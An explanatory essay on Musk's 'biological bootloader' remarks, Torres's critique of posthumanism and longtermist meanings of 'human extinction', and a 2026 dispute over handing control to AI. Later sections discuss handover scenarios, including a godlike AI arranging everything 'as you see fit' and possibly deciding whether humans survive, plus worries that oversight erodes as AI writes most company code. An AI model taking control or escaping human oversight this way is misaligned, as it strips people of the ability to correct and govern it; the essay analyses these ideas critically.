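Musk's best-known remark on the subject dates from 3 August 2014, according to Ginevra Davis's Arena Magazine essay *The Silicon Man*, discussed above. In the full wording given by Quotewise, he hoped that we were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was unfortunately "increasingly probable". In a later conversation excerpted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Elon Musk’s*, he says that we effectively are the bootloader for AI, and that the best case is to merge with it. TelecomLive's *Elon Musk warns again* describes a post on X in which he repeated a 2019 version of the remark, and treats it as a warning.

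In October 2026 Musk sounded much happier about the idea of humans as a bootloader for superintelligence. President Trump had just issued an executive order renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". Pearl (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* that Musk announced on 4 October that he preferred the new name, and agreed to rename one of his companies SpaceXSI. A supporter then pointed out that Musk had been "calling it SI in 2014", probably referring to his old bootloader tweet. Musk replied on 5 October that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

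In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) collects the reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying that the "richest man in the world is ready to replace humans with machines", and said Torres had long warned of this. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that Musk's "endgame is finally clear". On 10 October Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, wrote to Andreessen and another X user that Musk had claimed we were building a successor species and had suggested that AI models have moral patienthood, meaning that they matter morally for their own sake. He asked them whether they thought Musk was right.

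Ball's second point probably refers to another exchange that week. Anthropic had banned users from being cruel to its models, and Novak (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans* that Musk commented that cruelty to "something that believes it is experiencing pain is not ok". Someone can agree with Musk about cruelty and still want humans to keep the planet.

Torres says that many people took Musk's bootloader post to mean that superintelligence should replace our species, and discusses it among "human replacement narratives". This fits Torres's argument since 2024 that Musk doesn't mind humanity being replaced and cares only about what replaces it. The introduction to Torres's November 2025 Jacobin article, *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*, had already placed Musk among the tech titans who regard replacement by digital posthumans as progress.

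Marcus and Miller read more into Musk's words than the words support. Calling the spread of superintelligence a great success does not imply a wish for humanity to die out, and Musk leaves open what happens to the people who started it. His metaphor is not reassuring, though, because a bootloader stays on the computer after the operating system has started but has nothing left to do. He now described as a success what he had called unfortunate in 2014, and he did not make human survival a condition of it. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could* (2026) also describes the post as a recasting of his old warning, but notes that he still voices concern about AI safety.

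Musk's interviews that year clarify his position a little. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire*, he presented his companies at Davos in January as a way to save humanity, which may be the only intelligent life in the universe. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was "very pro-human" and wanted humans to be "along for the ride". He also said it would be good for intelligence to continue into the future, "ideally" including human intelligence, whereas most humanists consider its inclusion essential.

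Musk came closest to clarifying the post on 20 October, when the biographer Walter Isaacson interviewed him on a podcast. The edited Chinese translation, Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), does not mention the post, but it includes Musk's views on what will happen to humans. He says AI could still threaten our survival, and that no individual can stop the race to build it, so he would rather take part than watch. He does not think humans can stay in charge of machines that far surpass them. He hopes developers can make AI curious and truth-seeking, so that it finds human civilisation worth keeping. It would then watch us from a distance without trying to rule us, much as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve.

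In this forecast humans are marginalised but not extinct, and Musk once used nearly the same picture as a warning. He said in the Axios interview that humans could go the way of monkeys, confined to small pockets of the Earth, and proposed merging with AI as a way to avoid this. By October 2026 the reserve had become his hopeful scenario. Torres's description of Musk overstated his position in 2024, when it rested mainly on Neuralink, but it fits him better now. Still, Musk expects humans to lose control and has not said that he wants them gone.

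## Longtermists, transhumanists and the meaning of "human extinction"

Musk says openly that humans will lose control, but most of the people Torres places on Team Posthuman do not. Longtermists and transhumanists have spent decades warning about human extinction, and some have built their careers around preventing it. In Truthdig, Torres accuses them of a "sneaky move" in which they say "humanity" but mean something wider than *Homo sapiens*. Torres also thinks that anyone who wants posthumans is in effect working to get rid of us. The accusation of sneakiness is mostly unfair. Whether people who want posthumans are working towards our replacement depends on what posthumans would do.

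### What Bostrom and Ord mean by "humanity"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped establish the study of existential risk, defined such a risk in a 2013 paper as one that threatens the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life", or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. The definition doesn't mention *Homo sapiens*, so our replacement by a thriving civilisation of uploaded minds would not count as an existential catastrophe. But permanently losing the chance of a far better future could count as one, even if eight billion of us lived comfortably for a million years.

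In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He adds that if we ever give rise to new kinds of moral agents, the word "humanity" should include them.

Both philosophers are open about the wide meaning. Bostrom builds it into his definition, and Ord explains it in a book for the general public. Torres has a better case about how the phrase is understood outside the books, because someone who hears "we must prevent human extinction" in an interview will naturally think of the species. For most of the dangers longtermists talk about, such as engineered pandemics, this makes no difference. The distinction matters only when longtermists describe the future they hope for, and there they would do well to say "our species or its successors".

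Torres's main evidence against Ord is his statement in *The Precipice* that reaching our full potential would probably involve us "being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". Ord also writes that "forever preserving humanity as it now is may also squander our legacy". These passages show that he hopes for posthumans, but not that he wants them soon or wants them to replace people who would rather stay as they are. He objects to preserving humanity unchanged *forever*, which is compatible with the time limit in Torres's own definition of a humanist. The word "also" in the second quotation suggests that Ord sees a danger in changing ourselves badly too.

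By 2025 Torres was using Ord as an example of extinction neutralism, while conceding in Truthdig that Ord never says our species should then die out. But the passage doesn't support even the neutralist label. Neutralism implies indifference to our survival, and someone can hope for posthumans and still care what happens to everyone else.

### Would posthumans keep us?

Torres thinks it matters little whether such people care about us. Some, such as the transhumanist Ben Goertzel, expect "legacy humans" to live on alongside posthumans. Torres argues that this coexistence view would lead to replacement anyway:

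1. Posthumans will run the world, because they will be far more capable than we are.
2. They will have no economic, scientific or political use for us.
3. We will go on using finite resources that they could put to purposes they consider better.
4. They will therefore get rid of us or let us die out.
5. So anyone who helps to create posthumans is helping to end our species, whatever they hope will happen.

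The third step is true, but the amounts matter. In Torres's account, many of these people imagine posthumans living off Dyson swarms, vast numbers of solar collectors around a star. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that had surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave us all our sunlight and lose almost none of its energy.

However, a tiny share of an enormous amount can still be a lot. If an uploaded mind needed about 20 watts, as a human brain does, the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power roughly nine quadrillion of them, or about a million for every person now alive. Posthumans who wanted the greatest total wellbeing, regardless of whose it was, would have a strong reason to get rid of us. This is Derek Shiller's argument for replacing humans, with sunlight as the scarce resource.

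The fourth step therefore depends on what posthumans value. Torres's argument works well against a longtermist who wants to maximise total wellbeing and hopes posthumans will do the same, but less well against one who wants them to respect rights or keep promises. Keeping us alive would take so few of their resources that even a modest commitment of that kind might be enough for them to do it.

It is hard to say whether posthumans would have such a commitment. If the first ones are people who have uploaded or enhanced themselves, they will have parents and friends who haven't, and it would be strange if they suddenly stopped caring about them. But the tie could weaken over a few centuries, and shared ancestry has often failed to protect people from stronger neighbours. If Torres is right that coexistence is implausible, that is a good reason to stop the people who believe in it, but it doesn't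 make them pro-extinctionists.

Torres's argument also assumes that ordinary humans would still be around for posthumans to get rid of. Suppose instead that each generation makes a few changes to its children's genes, and after ten thousand years their descendants could no longer have children with us. *Homo sapiens* would be gone, so this would count as terminal extinction in Torres's sense, but nobody would have died early or lost their home to a rival. Palaeontologists call the disappearance of a species by evolving into another one pseudoextinction.

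*Why I am not a successionist*, the post quoted above on the AI safety community, distinguishes this case from replacement. It opposes handing the world to better beings for the same reason most of us would refuse to swap our families for kinder and cleverer strangers, but it accepts very gradual improvement if each generation endorses the next. The post raises the same concern as Torres about AI safety researchers who would welcome replacement, but it does not condemn transhumanism or longtermism as a whole.

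Asking whether each generation agrees to be replaced seems better than Torres's time limit, since forcing people out would be just as wrong in fifty thousand years as in fifty. The two tests rule out much the same things for now, because if superintelligence arrives within a decade or two, no generation will have time to agree to replacement.

### Torres's objection to "AI successionism"

Torres's objection to the term "AI successionism" also depends on the difference between transforming people and replacing them with machines. In October 2026 Torres wrote that the term covers only separate machines, which would displace humans "like an invasive species let loose on an island", and leaves out people who want to merge with machines or upload their minds. Torres expects the two camps to argue in public about which kind of replacement is best, and fears that readers will think the opponents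 of AI successionism are on humanity's side.

Torres is right that the term is too narrow to cover everyone who wants a posthuman future. But Sigal Samuel, one of the journalists Torres criticises for using it, also covered the other camp, reporting on the biologist in New York who wanted humans to merge with AI. In 2024 Torres called TESCREALists "mostly indifferent", but by October 2026 Torres claimed that most of them agreed, many explicitly, that posthumans should "usurp" humanity.

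The best-known people Torres cites are weak evidence for the stronger claim. According to Torres, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that we can survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and he has signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain digitised. He evidently wants a posthuman future for himself, but that is no evidence of what he wants for people who decline it.

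Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations" and that they carry risks. Torres takes this to mean that we need to overcome those risks "because transcendence is the ultimate end-goal". In the passage, Amodei describes transcendence only as a possibility. Torres grants that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out.

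In June 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, said yes when pressed, and went on to talk about radically transforming human beings. Many people found the hesitation damning. But a transhumanist might wonder whether "the human race" included the transformed people Thiel had in mind, so it's hard to tell whether he was indifferent to human survival or unsure what the question meant.

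Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, fits Torres's description best in one way and worst in another. Torres quotes him asking whether we are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around, and says that Yudkowsky's ideal future consists of digital beings in vast computer simulations. Torres also says that Yudkowsky compared keeping biological humans in a posthuman world to deliberately having a disabled child. If that is a fair summary, Yudkowsky thinks there may be moral reasons for our species not to continue, which goes beyond indifference.

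Yet Yudkowsky campaigns harder than almost anyone against building superintelligence. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill us all, and calls for an international halt. Torres says people who want posthumans are bringing about our replacement whatever their intentions. By that standard, we should also judge Yudkowsky by the effects of his actions, and a halt would keep *Homo sapiens* in charge for longer. He and Torres disagree about the distant future but want much the same thing from governments now.

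### Brennan's case against the TESCREAL label

Brennan uses Yudkowsky to argue more broadly against the TESCREAL label. Torres and Gebru put him in the same bundle as Marc Andreessen, but Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, while Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are to blame for deaths it could have prevented.

Brennan accepts that the two share the assumptions that human minds are not unique, that the future will become very strange quite soon, and that intelligences descended from us can and should spread to the stars. A medieval peasant would also find Republicans and Democrats rather similar, since both believe in elections and free speech. Brennan thinks pointing out the shared assumptions is useful to outsiders, but that Torres mistakenly treats people who share some of them as if they held all the same beliefs. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting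 to become posthuman or settle space.

Brennan also criticises Torres's call to "slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", replying that many disabled people and premature babies depend on technology to survive. This is a serious problem for Torres's vision of a good society, but it doesn't affect what Ord or Bostrom means by extinction.

In an October 2026 post on X, reproduced in the article on "AI successionism", Torres gave a general defence of the label, defining a TESCREAList as someone who accepts the dominant Silicon Valley worldview. This deals with Brennan's example, because an effective altruist who rejects that worldview is not a TESCREAList. But it also means that we can't infer what people want for our species from the movement they belong to. We have to look at what they have said, and nobody has done that for most effective altruists.

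### Handover

In autumn 2026 the argument shifted from whether humans would survive to whether they would stay in charge or hand control to AI. Someone building AI at one of the big companies told Teslo that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but was much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

Teslo considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete account of how handover might work. Scott Alexander has also defended handover and described several versions, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The names suggest that the AI would have very different amounts of power in each. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state does little more than protect people from violence and theft. In the "God" version, once we were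 satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, we would ask it to arrange everything "as you see fit". Teslo tentatively thinks Alexander favours this version.

If an AI were wiser and kinder than any government, overruling it would usually make things worse. Teslo doubts that we could ever establish that an AI was wiser and kinder. She also asks where most of humanity would have consented, what democracy would mean afterwards, and how people could remain useful to one another. The consent objection is the hardest to answer because it applies even if the AI is perfect. Alexander rejects an AI takeover by force, but a handover arranged by a few companies might not look very different to everyone else.

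Handover is not extinction under any of the definitions in this dispute, but it conflicts with Torres's humanism because it would marginalise humans. "God" adds a further risk, because an AI that is allowed to arrange everything as it sees fit is also allowed to decide whether humans continue to exist. If it found Shiller's argument convincing, nobody could overrule it. People could reduce the danger by insisting in advance that the AI keep humans alive and free, but that would mean trusting it less than Alexander's proposal requires.

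Teslo's estimate of 30–40% support in the AI safety community is best treated as the informed impression of a newcomer to San Francisco. According to Williams, Teslo thinks the share is even higher inside the AI companies. The public seems much less keen. Teslo reports in *Building an unpopular world* (2026) that the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia, and the respondents did not find those visions desirable.

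### Amodei's disavowal

The dispute reached the heads of the AI companies on 25 November 2026, a week after Anthropic's stock market debut. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. They argued that this would be like people driving less once self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. That is a good argument for letting the car steer, but the passenger still chooses where to go, and under a full handover the AI would choose that too.

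Rivals had already spoken out publicly. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball of OpenAI called support for handover a "silent consensus" and told Mills that the view was extremely common in AI safety circles, though not everyone who held it thought it was good.

Amodei replied on X the same day that he did not believe we should "surrender human free will" to AI, and that it was "absurd" to suggest he did. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", as Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he opposes letting AI govern but thinks that giving it more freedom in tasks such as driving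 a car or designing a cancer drug is clearly desirable in many cases. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

Some of his earlier remarks sound worse out of context. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that in 2024 he predicted AI systems would "be the leaders" and would be "ordering humans" around. Mills makes clear that he meant research laboratories, where an AI might direct the work as a professor directs graduate students. In February 2026 he said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but he was referring to life-critical and safety-critical cases. He has also said that humans should stay in charge of many decisions even if that makes the decisions worse.

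A suggestion in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to reconcile with the disavowal. He describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, but he presents this as one possibility and says the AIs' judgements could derive from human values.

Williams does not believe the disavowal. He thinks it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, disagrees and says that Amodei's reply matches his other public statements. The closest thing to contrary evidence Mowshowitz found was a 2023 Anthropic slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and he doubts that it went through full corporate approval. On the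 public record, Mowshowitz has the better case about what Amodei has advocated. Williams's evidence about Amodei's colleagues shows that handover has support within the company, but it can't establish what Amodei himself believes.

It is less clear that a company can automate nearly everything and still avoid handover. Amodei said he didn't expect it to be safe for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to build successive frontier models on its own, and that we may want limits on this. But he did not say where to set them, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic had told investors that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. People at Anthropic could end up approving decisions they no longer understand, even if nobody there favours handover.

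Boaz Barak of OpenAI hopes that monitoring, and aligned AIs that stay ahead of dangerous ones, could keep humans in control. Mowshowitz points out that this requires a cap on the pace of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to impose. Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know that handing control to AI is unwanted but have no better plan. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence. Torres, who according to Brennan supports a moratorium on AI research, would also stop the companies before they build it.
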